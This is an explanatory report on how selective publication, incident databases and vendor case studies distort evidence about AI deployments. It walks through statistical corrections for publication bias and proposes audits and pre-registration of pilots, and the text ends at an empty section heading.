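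Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, read the MIT NANDA study several times and could not find where the 95% figure came from. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quotes him calling on the researchers to release their data or retract the study.

The researchers also had an interest in the result. They concluded that most AI tools fail because they do not learn or remember, and they named NANDA among the technologies that would help. According to Wiblin, all four work on AI agents. This gives them a reason to publish failures, just as vendors have a reason to publish successes, though it does not make their numbers wrong. Wiblin adds that the pilots ran on models from 2024, so even an accurate failure rate may now be out of date.

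### Surveys that asked something else

For *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025. It asked them to estimate what percentage of their organisation's AI experiments had moved into production. A quarter answered 40% or more, and 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months.

The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) misreports a share of respondents as a share of pilots. Deloitte found that a quarter of respondents had deployed at least 40% of their experiments, which does not determine the share of pilots that reached production. If that quarter had deployed exactly 40% of their experiments and the rest none, the average would be 10%. If that quarter had deployed all of theirs and the rest just under 40%, the average would be about 55%.

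Deloitte surveyed only organisations that already had at least one AI system in daily use, which excluded any company whose pilots had all failed. The NANDA funnel, by contrast, counted companies that had never run a pilot. Deloitte's respondents also influenced or managed their companies' AI projects, which gave them some reason to report progress. The same group of companies could therefore look much more successful in Deloitte's survey than in NANDA's funnel.

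Survey results depend as much on how success is defined as on who responds. *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up* (Zava, 2026) says that about three in four business leaders reported positive returns in *Accountable Acceleration* (Wharton Human-AI Research and GBK Collective, 2025). A manager whose staff save an hour a week could truthfully report a positive return in the Wharton survey and no marked effect on profit in NANDA's.

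### How incidents get into a database

Incident databases are even more selective than failure surveys, because they collect reports of harm involving AI and leave out systems that work.

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* explains that US law requires the aviation industry to report accidents, but that no such rule applied to AI. The database therefore consists of cases notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. To build the first collection, a research assistant searched Google and opened relevant links from the first three pages of results.

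*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents by 2026. 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the 5,866 submissions, usually after coming across a news article. If a few of these people lost interest, the database would record fewer new incidents even if AI caused as much harm as before. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) adds that only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media reach the database, and almost all of those that do come from English-language reports.

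The OECD runs a largely automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards in the news. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service first groups articles about the same event. OpenAI models then sort the events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become separate entries. A death and the resulting lawsuit months later may therefore appear as two incidents.

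Duplicates and general articles about a problem can considerably inflate the count of cases in an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries in the OECD monitor about American chatbot users and self-harm in 2025. After they removed entries of both kinds, three individual cases remained.

Most harm probably never reaches either database. For harm to be recorded, someone has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved and tell a journalist or someone else who will publish it. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user can spread online within hours. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring system in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single applicant can see the pattern, and the lender may replace the system before anyone finds it.

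The companies with the most incidents tend to be the best known. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that Tesla, Facebook and Google had the most incidents in the AI Incident Database, with 39, 36 and 28. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, OpenAI had more than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI runs the most widely used chatbot, so it would probably rank near the top of such a list even if its products were safer than its rivals'.

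### More incidents, less harm per use

The number of reported incidents can rise because AI fails more often, because people use it more or because the press pays more attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI increases reporting, while individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that the loss of coverage is probably the larger effect. Similarly, a company's own count of abuse rises when the company gets better at detecting it.

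Mengesha and colleagues tried to distinguish harm from use by asking how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when American users sought support.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated bad responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
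| Bad responses per 100 conversations | 60 | 33 |

The database entries rose sixfold, and the estimated number of bad responses rose by about 70%. But conversations tripled, so the share of them that went badly fell by almost half. Someone deciding whether newer chatbots are safer needs the share, while someone planning crisis services also needs the total.

These estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots. OpenAI had also measured bad responses in especially challenging conversations, so the percentages may be too high for ordinary ones. Allowing for uncertainty in their estimates, Mengesha and colleagues put the chance that use rose while harm per conversation fell at 59%, and the chance that both rose at 10%. The remaining cases were too close to call.

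### When nobody knows how much goes unreported

An incident count alone puts only wide bounds on the true number of failures. Suppose hospitals use the invented discharge-letter tool for one million letters in a year, and a public database lists 20 letters that harmed a patient. Without knowing how often such harm is reported, the true number of harmful letters could be anywhere from 20 to one million.

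Assuming a reporting rate narrows the range. If between 5% and 20% of harmful letters reach the database, the 20 recorded there imply a true number between 100 (20 / 0.20) and 400 (20 / 0.05). *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) discusses such bounds for incident data, which widen as the unreported share grows.

Now suppose that a year later the hospitals use the tool for two million letters and the database lists 60 harmful ones.

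| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Listed incidents per million letters | 20 | 30 |
| Harmful letters per million, if 20% reach the database | 100 | 150 |
| Harmful letters per million, if 5% reach the database | 400 | 600 |

If the share of incidents reported stayed the same, the tool became 50% more dangerous per letter. But a scandal in the first year might have made doctors more alert and raised that share from 5% to 20%. The rate of harmful letters would then have fallen from 400 per million to 150. We know that listed incidents tripled and exactly how many letters there were, but we can't tell from this which case is true. The tool became more dangerous only if the reported share grew by less than half.

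All these figures depend on each listed incident being real and appearing only once. Duplicates like those in the OECD monitor could make even the lower bound too high.

### Crash reports with mileage

Automated driving in the United States has much better data. The federal road safety regulator requires companies to report crashes, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes how many miles its cars have driven with nobody behind the wheel. By the end of June 2026 the total was 271 million miles across Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

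Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% (55) fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, which implies about three where 58 were expected. It also reports 82% (357) fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, which implies about 78 where 435 were expected. A list of those 78 crashes without the mileage could easily persuade a reader that driverless taxis are dangerous.

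Three serious crashes are too few to estimate the reduction precisely. If we treat the human figure as exact and allow for chance in Waymo's count, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. But the estimate has changed little as the mileage has grown. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) put it at 92% at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) put it at 94% at 220 million.

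Hawkins also reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. The human baseline is debatable too, because it includes people who are drunk, tired or speeding, and people whose old cars lack automatic emergency braking. Sober drivers in new cars would be a tougher comparison. But if they had half as many serious crashes as the average, they would still have had about 29 over this distance, compared with Waymo's three. The baseline for airbag crashes would have to be more than five times too high to eliminate Waymo's advantage.

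Waymo's human benchmark covers only surface streets, so the comparison is not evidence about freeway driving. Comparing humans and taxis in the same areas keeps Waymo from gaining an advantage by choosing safe cities, but the taxis might still drive on easier streets or at quieter times than the average driver. All five areas have mild winters, so the result may not apply to a city with months of snow.

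Waymo chose to publish its mileage, and a company whose cars crash more often has less reason to publish its own. Waymo's record is therefore good evidence about its own taxis but does not show how safe other companies' driverless cars are.

### Why successes and failures do not average out

A reader can't estimate a tool's success rate by combining vendors' success stories with an equal number of failure reports. Nearly all the cases in the first group are successes and nearly all in the second are failures, so the combined rate is about 50% whether the tool works at 10% of sites or at 99%.

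Pooling published successes and failures does not remove the selection effect, because the share of successes still depends on how many of each are published. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use a tool, and it works well at 900 of them. The vendor publishes 90 of the successes, and journalists report 30 of the 100 failures. Successes then make up 75% of the published cases. If the vendor hires more writers and publishes 270 successes, the share rises to 90%, which is correct only because 30% of the successes and 30% of the failures are now published. If the vendor publishes 600, the share rises to 95%, even though the tool still works well at 90% of the hospitals.

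The reports also often measure different things. A success story usually covers months of use at one site, while an incident report may cover a single event. The same hospital could appear in both collections if the tool saved its doctors time every day but once produced a letter that didn't mention that a patient's blood thinner had been stopped.

Success and failure reports are more useful for setting bounds on the share of sites where a tool works, provided readers know the total number of sites and use one definition of success. If 90 of 1,000 hospitals are known successes and 30 are known failures, the tool works at between 9% and 97% of them. Each additional known result, success or failure, narrows that range by 0.1 percentage points.

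## Measuring and correcting for missing results

Nobody has a complete record of AI deployments, so nobody can directly measure how misleading the published ones are. Complete records do exist in a few other fields, and researchers have compared them with what outsiders could read.

### Antidepressants in the journals and at the regulator

A company seeking US approval for a drug must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the FDA, including those that went badly. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compared the FDA's files with journal articles on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in 12,564 patients.

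| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared successful. In the FDA's files, the success rate was 51%.

Missing articles account for only about half of the gap. If the journals had described every published trial as the FDA did, 37 of the 51 (73%) would have looked successful. The other half comes from 11 trials that the FDA did not consider positive but whose articles conveyed a positive result. Together, the two problems produced an effective selection ratio of about 15, because the doctor saw odds of 48 to 3 when the true odds were 38 to 36.

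The average benefit was less distorted. The standardised effect (the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores) averaged 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, an overstatement of about a third. Many of the unsuccessful trials probably found some benefit, but too little to be statistically significant, so adding them back lowers the average only moderately. Counting success stories can therefore mislead a reader more than averaging measured gains.

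Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer drugs. The FDA judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven appeared with their disappointing results, six went unpublished, and a single favourable article combined the remaining two. By the same calculation as before, the effective selection ratio fell to about 2.4. The average effect was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA data, and the gap disappeared when Turner and colleagues included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

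Laws and journal rules that require registration may explain the improvement. But the evidence for the improvement is thin, because five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, so one company's decisions could have changed the result considerably.

### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge is a small change, such as a clearer letter or a reminder, that encourages people to do something without forcing or paying them. For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos obtained the results of every trial run by two American teams that design nudges for public bodies. One is a federal office, and the other is the North American branch of the Behavioural Insights Team, which works mostly with cities. Both teams recorded all their trials, whatever the result. After leaving out trials that could not be compared, DellaVigna and Linos were left with 126 trials covering 23 million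 people.

The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by 8.7 percentage points in 26 comparable trials from academic journals, and by 1.4 points in the two teams' trials.

Part of this gap reflects real differences between the nudges. The academics, for instance, more often met people in person, while the government teams relied on letters and emails. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to these differences. On that estimate, selection alone multiplied the journals' average by 2.4, from about 3.6 points to 8.7.

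The sample sizes explain why selection had such a large effect. According to DellaVigna and Linos (2020), an earlier working paper, the median group that received a nudge had 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the government trials. A typical government trial could reliably detect an effect of 0.8 points. A typical journal trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, so a trial of a weaker nudge needed luck to reach significance.

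The working paper also reported forecasts of the government teams' average result. The median forecast was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure, but the median among professional nudge practitioners was 1.95. Practitioners may have done better because they had seen ordinary results as well as published ones. If so, a consultant who has installed an AI tool at thirty hospitals may be a better guide than someone who has read thirty case studies, provided the consultant has no reason to oversell it.

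### An energy programme that began in favourable places

Selection can mislead even when every trial is sound and every result is available. The American company Opower sent households reports that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to save. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) covers 111 randomised trials of these reports in 8.6 million households.

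Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites, with 508,000 households, to predict the average saving at the next 101. Two standard ways of adjusting for differences between households gave predictions of about 1.67% and 1.92%, but the true average was 1.26%. The adjustments did not help, and one made the prediction worse. Nationally, the error would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

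The first sites were unusual in ways that household data did not capture. Utilities in environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities also started with households that used a lot of electricity and had more to save. Allcott considers these sensible choices for the utilities, but they made the early results poor predictors of later ones.

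A surgical example in the same paper had more serious consequences. In the 1990s, two large trials found that an operation on the arteries of the neck was relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. The trials had accepted only experienced surgeons and institutions with low death rates, and death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. AI tools that do well at leading teaching hospitals could similarly disappoint elsewhere. Results from an innovative organisation can also understate a new programme's benefits elsewhere, because the organisation may already have solved the problems that the programme addresses.

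| Evidence | What outsiders would have expected | Fuller record | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older antidepressants | 0.41 | 0.31 | 1.3 times |
| Newer antidepressants | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1.2 times |
| Nudges | 8.7 points | 1.4 points | 6.2 times, or about 2.4 from selection alone |
| Home energy reports | 1.67% to 1.92% | 1.26% | 1.3 to 1.5 times |

None of these figures applies directly to AI. But small, unregistered AI pilots are more like the nudge studies than like drug trials, so their published gains could plausibly be twice as large as the typical gain.

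### Funnel plots and the methods built on them

Without a complete record, statisticians look for signs of selection in the published results. If publication depends on statistical significance, small published studies report larger effects, on average, than large ones because of the winner's curse.

A funnel plot can show whether results are missing. Each study is a point, with estimated effect on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis. When no results are missing, large studies cluster near the top and small ones spread out evenly below them. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one of the lower corners is empty.

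Egger's test checks for the same asymmetry with a regression, which fits a straight line to the studies:

estimate / standard error = a + b × (1 / standard error)

Without selection, a should be about zero. A value clearly different from zero suggests that effects depend on study size.

That dependence can also arise when no results are missing. Ten doctors trained intensively in a small pilot may really gain more than doctors in a thousand-person deployment who received only an email. A funnel plot can also be symmetrical when results are missing. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports funnel plots of the published antidepressant trials described above. The plots showed no sign that small trials reported larger benefits, although 23 of the 74 trials were missing. Each drug had only about four published trials, too few to give much chance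 of seeing a pattern.

Trim-and-fill uses the funnel plot to produce a corrected estimate. It removes some of the small studies with large effects, finds the centre of the rest, then puts the removed studies back and adds an invented mirror image of each. The corrected estimate is the average of the real and invented studies. The method assumes that the missing studies are those with the smallest effects, but journals usually select on significance, which also depends on sample size. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns that trim-and-fill generally fails to correct for real bias and can change the estimate when there is no bias.

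PET-PEESE is a pair of regressions. The first, PET, multiplies Egger's equation by the standard error:

estimate = b + a × standard error

Here b is the effect expected in a study so large that its standard error is zero. PEESE replaces the standard error with its square because nearly all precise studies of a real effect reach significance, so selection hardly inflates their estimates. Analysts usually run PET first and report the PEESE figure if PET finds an effect.

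The choice between PET and PEESE can change the corrected estimate a great deal. Suppose a precise study with a standard error of 2 minutes finds a saving of 6 minutes, and a noisier one with a standard error of 6 minutes finds a saving of 14. Their simple average is 10 minutes. At a standard error of zero, the PET line through the two points gives a saving of 2 minutes, while the PEESE curve gives 5.

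Both versions assume that nothing except selection links effects to study size. They can also fail badly when researchers try several analyses and report whichever is significant, a practice called p-hacking. According to Replication Index's *Beyond Carter et al. (2019)* (2025), p-hacking in small samples can make PET estimate a true effect of 0.2 as −0.4, so a helpful treatment would appear harmful.

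### Looking at significant results and the threshold

The p-curve method uses only significant results, usually those with a p-value below 0.05, so it does not matter how many nonsignificant results are missing. If a treatment does nothing, significant p-values are spread evenly, with 20% of them between 0.04 and 0.05 and 20% below 0.01. If it works and the studies have 80% power, about 74% are below 0.01 and only 3% are between 0.04 and 0.05. An analyst can therefore estimate the studies' power from the shape of the curve and use it to calculate the effect.

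P-curve assumes that every significant result had the same chance of publication. P-hacking breaks this assumption because it tends to produce p-values just below 0.05. P-curve is also less reliable when effects vary widely between studies, because studies with larger effects are more likely to be significant and so to be included.

A caliper test compares the number of results in two narrow bands, one just above the significance threshold and one just below it. Without selection, the two numbers should be about equal. DellaVigna and Linos made a similar comparison with wider bands, using the t-statistic (an estimate divided by its standard error), which must exceed about 1.96 for significance. Over four times as many journal papers had their most significant result between 1.96 and 2.96 as between 0.96 and 1.96. The government trials showed no such jump.

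A jump in the number of results just above the significance threshold is good evidence of selection, but a caliper test gives no corrected estimate. It also needs many results near the threshold, and it cannot detect selection that doesn't depend on significance. For example, if a vendor published only savings above 10% and its pilots varied in size, its published results would show no jump at a t-statistic of 1.96.

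### A small selection model

A selection model has two parts, one for how studies produce results and one for which results get published. Analysts fit both parts together to the published results. Vevea and Hedges's 1995 version divides p-values into bands and gives each band its own relative chance of publication. A common simplification has only three unknowns: the average effect, how much effects vary, and one ratio comparing chances of publication.

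Suppose many hospitals test the discharge-letter tool, and each measures the daily time saved per doctor with a standard error of five minutes. A saving must then exceed 9.8 minutes to be statistically significant. Of the 30 public results, 20 are significant savings, which average 12.5 minutes, and the other 10 average 3.5 minutes. The average of all 30 is 9.5 minutes.

To keep the example simple, assume that the true saving is the same everywhere. Each possible true saving then implies a different pattern of results:

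| True saving | Average of significant savings | Average of other results | Share significant before selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 11.7 | −0.3 | 2.5% |
| 5 minutes | 12.5 | 3.5 | 17% |
| 9.5 minutes | 13.7 | 5.7 | 48% |

Both published averages are consistent with a true saving of five minutes. In the model, every result within a group is equally likely to be published, so selection does not affect these averages.

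If the tool saves five minutes, 17% of pilots should find a significant saving, which is odds of about 0.2. The odds among published pilots are 20 to 10, or 2, so the selection ratio is about ten, meaning that significant savings were about ten times as likely to be published as other results. If all the significant savings were published, there were about 119 pilots, of which 89 are missing. If only half were published, there were about 237 pilots. The model estimates only the ratio, so it can't be used to tell these cases apart.

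The estimate is fragile because it depends heavily on ten results. If they had averaged 2.3 minutes instead of 3.5, which could easily happen by chance, the estimated true saving would have been about three minutes. If they had averaged 4.7, it would have been about seven. Real selection models use every individual estimate and allow the true effect to vary, but they also need a reasonable number of disappointing results.

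Andrews and Kasy's method requires fewer assumptions when researchers have repeated the original studies. Without selection, an original result of 10 followed by a repeat of 2 should be as common as an original of 2 followed by a repeat of 10. If the first pattern occurs five times as often, results of 10 were five times as likely to be published as results of 2. This works only if the repeats use the same method on the same kind of people and are made public regardless of their results. Once the ratio is known, the method can also correct a single study, which helps a buyer who has only one.

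When no replications exist, their approach assumes that true effects do not depend on a study's precision. DellaVigna and Linos applied a version of it to the nudge trials published in journals, and the average effect fell from 8.6 points to 3.2, much closer to the 1.4 points in the government trials. They also found that assuming a single bell curve of true effects, as is usual, would have biased the result.

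### Corrections checked against replications

In 2020 Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson tested the main corrections for missing results on 15 topics in psychology. Each topic had a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many published studies, and a replication in which many laboratories followed one preregistered plan and reported their results regardless of outcome. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the meta-analyses gave effects nearly three times as large on average as the replications did, and that trim-and-fill, PET-PEESE and the three-parameter selection model did not bring them meaningfully closer.

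The corrections may have failed, or the two kinds of study may have measured different effects. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, tried to separate these explanations. They removed every significant result in the expected direction from 13 of the meta-analyses, on the assumption that any of these results might have been published because of bias. The average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but in 62% of cases the estimate was still larger than the replication's.

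Publication bias alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though p-hacking could have inflated some of the results they kept. Lewis and colleagues suggest that researchers often adapt their materials to the people they study, while the replications used standard materials everywhere. If a vendor's engineers spend months adapting an AI tool to one hospital, the gain may likewise be real but larger than a standard installation would bring, and correcting for publication bias would not remove that difference.

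A good correction should also leave unbiased evidence essentially unchanged. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) tested this on replications that were published regardless of their results. For a well-known experiment on how wording affects choices, several corrections gave essentially the same answer as no correction. Of 27 other replications, three showed moderate evidence of bias even though none could have been present.

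Different correction methods often give different estimates from the same studies. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) discusses research on whether self-control runs out with use. The estimated effect was close to zero with PET and 0.33 with the three-parameter selection model.

Robust Bayesian meta-analysis fits many models instead of choosing one, and gives more weight to those that explain the data better. The version in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) combines 36 models, including selection models, PET, PEESE and models that assume no publication bias. Published experiments on precognition gave overwhelming evidence that people can sense the future, but that evidence largely disappeared after correction. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024)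 reports that robust Bayesian meta-analysis has outperformed earlier methods when results could be checked against a trustworthy answer.

However, no correction method is the most accurate in every case. In *Complete Results*, a benchmark that runs the methods on simulated data, the five most accurate had average ranks between 7.4 and 8.4. This is a reason to be wary of a meta-analysis that reports only one correction.

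### Corrected estimates for generative AI

Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, collected 45 papers on people using generative AI for real work tasks. They could convert the results of 41 into percentage changes, which gave them 1,161 estimates.

| Way of summarising the evidence | Average gain in productivity |
|---|---|
| Figures in the abstracts of 20 papers | 33% |
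| Simple average of all estimates | 26.2% |
| Average that allows for precision and for related estimates | 16.7% |
| The same, corrected with PET | 7.4% |
| The same, corrected with PEESE | 16.7% |

Coupé and Wu prefer the PEESE estimate of the average, 17%, following the usual rule of reporting PEESE when PET finds an effect. A reader who skimmed the abstracts would come away with an average twice as high, and more than four times the PET estimate.

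There is some reason to take PET's lower figure seriously. PEESE did not change the estimate because its correction term was small and not statistically significant, whereas PET's was large and significant. PET also fits the data better on the criterion Coupé and Wu use to choose how to weight the estimates. But true effects vary greatly between tasks, and small studies may have tested tasks that suit AI unusually well, in which case PET would correct too much. Between 7% and 17% is a fair summary for these tasks and tools, most of which date from 2024 or earlier.

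Corrections have had a larger effect on research about students. A 2025 meta-analysis of 51 studies by Wang and Fan found that ChatGPT raised learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations, according to the abstract reproduced by HumanProgress. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* reanalyzed the same evidence and found no support for a benefit to performance, perceptions of learning or higher-order thinking. ChatGPT may still have a real benefit that these studies were too poor to show. The journal retracted the original meta-analysis in April 2026, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*.

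In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and colleagues then examined the wider literature, using 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses. They found strong evidence of severe publication bias and extreme differences between studies. Most of the meta-analyses had reported significant benefits, according to NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado.

Narrower reviews have found less bias. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics teaching, put the chance of publication bias at 27%. Its adjusted estimate was 0.50, but the 95% interval ran from 0.00 to 0.72, so the benefit could be negligible or large. For learning to program, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found no asymmetry with Egger's test, and trim-and-fill added no missing studies, so the estimate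 didn't change. That estimate was small, staying between 0.06 and 0.21 when any one study was left out. Passing these tests is only weak reassurance, because the antidepressant trials passed a visual check for asymmetry with almost a third of their results missing.

### Why case studies defeat these methods

Every correction described above needs a standard error or a p-value for each result, and case studies almost never give either. Klarna, for instance, did not say how much the time per errand varied, so a reader cannot place its result on a funnel plot.

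Case studies also lack a common measure. Even among academic papers, Coupé and Wu had to compare lines of code with creativity scores, and four of the 45 papers did not give enough information to calculate a percentage. A collection of customer stories might report minutes saved at one company, fewer repeat inquiries at another and happier staff at a third, and these results could not be meaningfully averaged.

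Asking vendors for standard errors would solve only part of the problem. An assistant that handles 2.3 million chats produces very precise averages, so its result would sit at the top of a funnel plot and PET would treat it as almost free of bias. These methods detect selection that favours lucky estimates from small studies, but not a vendor's choice of a customer for whom the tool works unusually well. Opower's first ten sites also had precise results and real savings, but those results overstated what later sites would achieve.

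Another difficulty for selection models is that vendors publish hardly any disappointing results. If vendors publish none, researchers cannot estimate a selection ratio from the data. Vendors also choose cases based on features that no statistical model includes, such as whether the customer is famous or whether its lawyers will approve the quotation.

### Results under several selection ratios

When analysts cannot estimate the selection ratio from the data, they can assume several values and show the result for each. Lewis and colleagues explain how to do this for averages. If successes are five times as likely to be published as disappointing results, each published disappointing result should count five times to make up for those that are missing.

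Applied to the 30 pilots in the selection model above, the calculation gives:

| Assumed selection ratio | Average saving |
|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 9.5 minutes |
| 4 | 6.5 minutes |
| 10 | 5.0 minutes |
| 30 | 4.1 minutes |
| Unlimited (significant savings ignored) | 3.5 minutes |

The tool saves time under every assumption. A hospital that would buy it to save three minutes does not need to know the ratio, but one that needs to save eight should look for better evidence. The last row is a deliberate overcorrection, because it discards real successes along with lucky ones.

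*Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues, 2026) reports results in this way, both with a ratio of 4 and with the favoured results left out. The approach also improves forecasts. When Li and colleagues used published studies to predict the results of large replications with infants, assuming some publication bias made their predicted ranges more accurate. Some ranges were still too narrow because the published studies and the replications also differed in ways other than selection.

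For case studies that report only success or failure, the analyst assumes several values for the ratio of the publication rate of successes to that of failures, and divides the published odds of success by each. These values can be based on fields with fuller records. The effective ratio was about 2.4 for newer antidepressants, 10 for nudges in journals and 15 for older antidepressants, and Andrews and Kasy found ratios above 30 in laboratory research. Values of 1, 3, 10 and 30 would cover that range. For incident lists and press reports, the ratio should be below 1 because failures are more likely to appear there. If a collection contains no failures, no assumed ratio can correct it, and the analyst needs new information.

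### A follow-up audit

One way to find missing results is to list every deployment that vendors and governments named on a given date and find out what happened to each one two years later. Researchers could then count the deployments that stopped after the publicity, an outcome the original accounts rarely report. Web archives keep old copies of many customer pages, so researchers could start with a list from December 2024 and check it now.

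The researchers would first fix the date and the sources, such as the customer pages of the twenty largest vendors and two government showcases. They would include every deployment named there, since choosing the interesting ones would bring selection back. For each, they would record the task, the claimed result and, if known, the AI model. They would also define the possible outcomes in advance:

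- still in use for the same task
- in use on a smaller scale or with more human help
- replaced by another AI system
- stopped without an AI replacement
- unknown

Researchers would next contact the customers, because vendors may not know how a deployment turned out or may prefer not to say. Public registers and freedom of information requests could fill some gaps where the customer is a public body. Two people who do not know what the vendor claimed should classify each case independently, so that an impressive claim does not influence them.

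Some customers will not answer. Suppose the list has 200 deployments, of which 90 are still in use in some form, 50 have ended and 60 are unknown. The share still in use is then between 45% and 75%. Dropping the unknown cases would give 64%, but that could be too high because customers who abandoned a tool may be less willing to talk about it.

The researchers could narrow the range by picking 20 of the 60 unknown deployments at random and pursuing them persistently by telephone, through former staff and with formal requests. If eight of the 20 turn out to be in use, about 24 of the 60 probably are, which makes the overall share 57%. Allowing for chance in such a small sample gives a range of roughly 51% to 64%.

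The audit should also ask why each deployment ended and, where possible, repeat the original measurement. A hospital may drop a good tool for a better one, or keep a poor tool because its contract has three years to run. If the customers on the list first reported average savings of 16% and now measure 11%, the drop would give some idea of how much luck contributed to the first figure, though software updates and staff changes could also explain it.

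Organisations abandon ordinary software as well, so the researchers need a comparison. They could apply the same procedure to customer stories that the same vendors published in the same month about products without AI. If 30% of the AI deployments and 28% of the others had ended after two years, there would be little reason to blame AI.

The list would still omit pilots that failed before anyone publicised them. Vendors tend to publicise their most successful customers, so the share still in use is probably higher on the list than among all deployments. If half of the publicised deployments last two years, a buyer should expect its own to have a less than even chance of lasting that long, unless it has good reason to think its site is unusually suitable.

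## Ways to record and report deployment outcomes

A follow-up audit can cover only deployments that someone publicised. To learn about pilots that failed before anyone publicised them, outsiders need records that organisations started before they knew the outcomes.

### The loss that each practice prevents

The simplest record of a pilot is a public entry with the tool's name, the site, the start date and the planned end date. If no results follow, outsiders still know about the pilot and can ask what happened.

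Some psychology studies are published as Registered Reports, which a journal accepts on the strength of the study's plan, promising to publish the result whatever it is. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a comparison in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported a positive result, but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports did. The odds of a positive result were therefore 24 for standard papers and about 0.8 for Registered Reports, which gives an effective selection ratio of about 30 if both groups of researchers tested equally promising ideas. The true ratio is probably lower, because researchers who doubt an idea have more reason to want guaranteed publication.

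Medical trials provide similar evidence. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by one American institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a benefit on the main measure, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to declare that measure in advance. Ordinary care had also improved by then, so new treatments had less to add.

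An organisation that registers only that a pilot exists can still pick the most flattering measure afterwards, so the entry should name the main measure and the comparison. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* also cites a review of 82 articles on machine learning for equations of fluid flow. The authors claimed to beat older methods in 93% of them, but 79% of those claims relied on a weak comparison. A hospital could flatter a drafting tool in the same way by comparing it with dictation to a typist when most of its doctors already use a template.

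The entry also needs a stopping rule. Suppose a tool makes no difference, and a manager tests the results after each of five equal batches of letters, planning to stop at the first statistically significant difference. The chance of finding one is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single test. The rule should also cover safety, because a team that has spent months on a tool will be tempted to explain away the first dangerous error.

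Random allocation keeps self-selection from biasing the comparison. When more people want licences than there are licences, an organisation can hold a lottery among the applicants with almost no extra effort and use those who miss out as a comparison group. An organisation with several sites can randomise the order in which they start. Either way, the result applies only to people and sites that applied, unless the organisation also gives some licences to staff who did not volunteer, as the British business department did.

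A closure report records how a pilot ended and why, whatever the outcome. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* suggests separating sound studies that found no effect from badly run ones, with a third group for studies that could be either. Sorting pilots the same way would help, since a pilot that failed because nobody had set up the logins reveals almost nothing about the tool.

Two more habits take a line each: reporting failures with the number of attempts, and dating each result by model version.

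### A one-page deployment record

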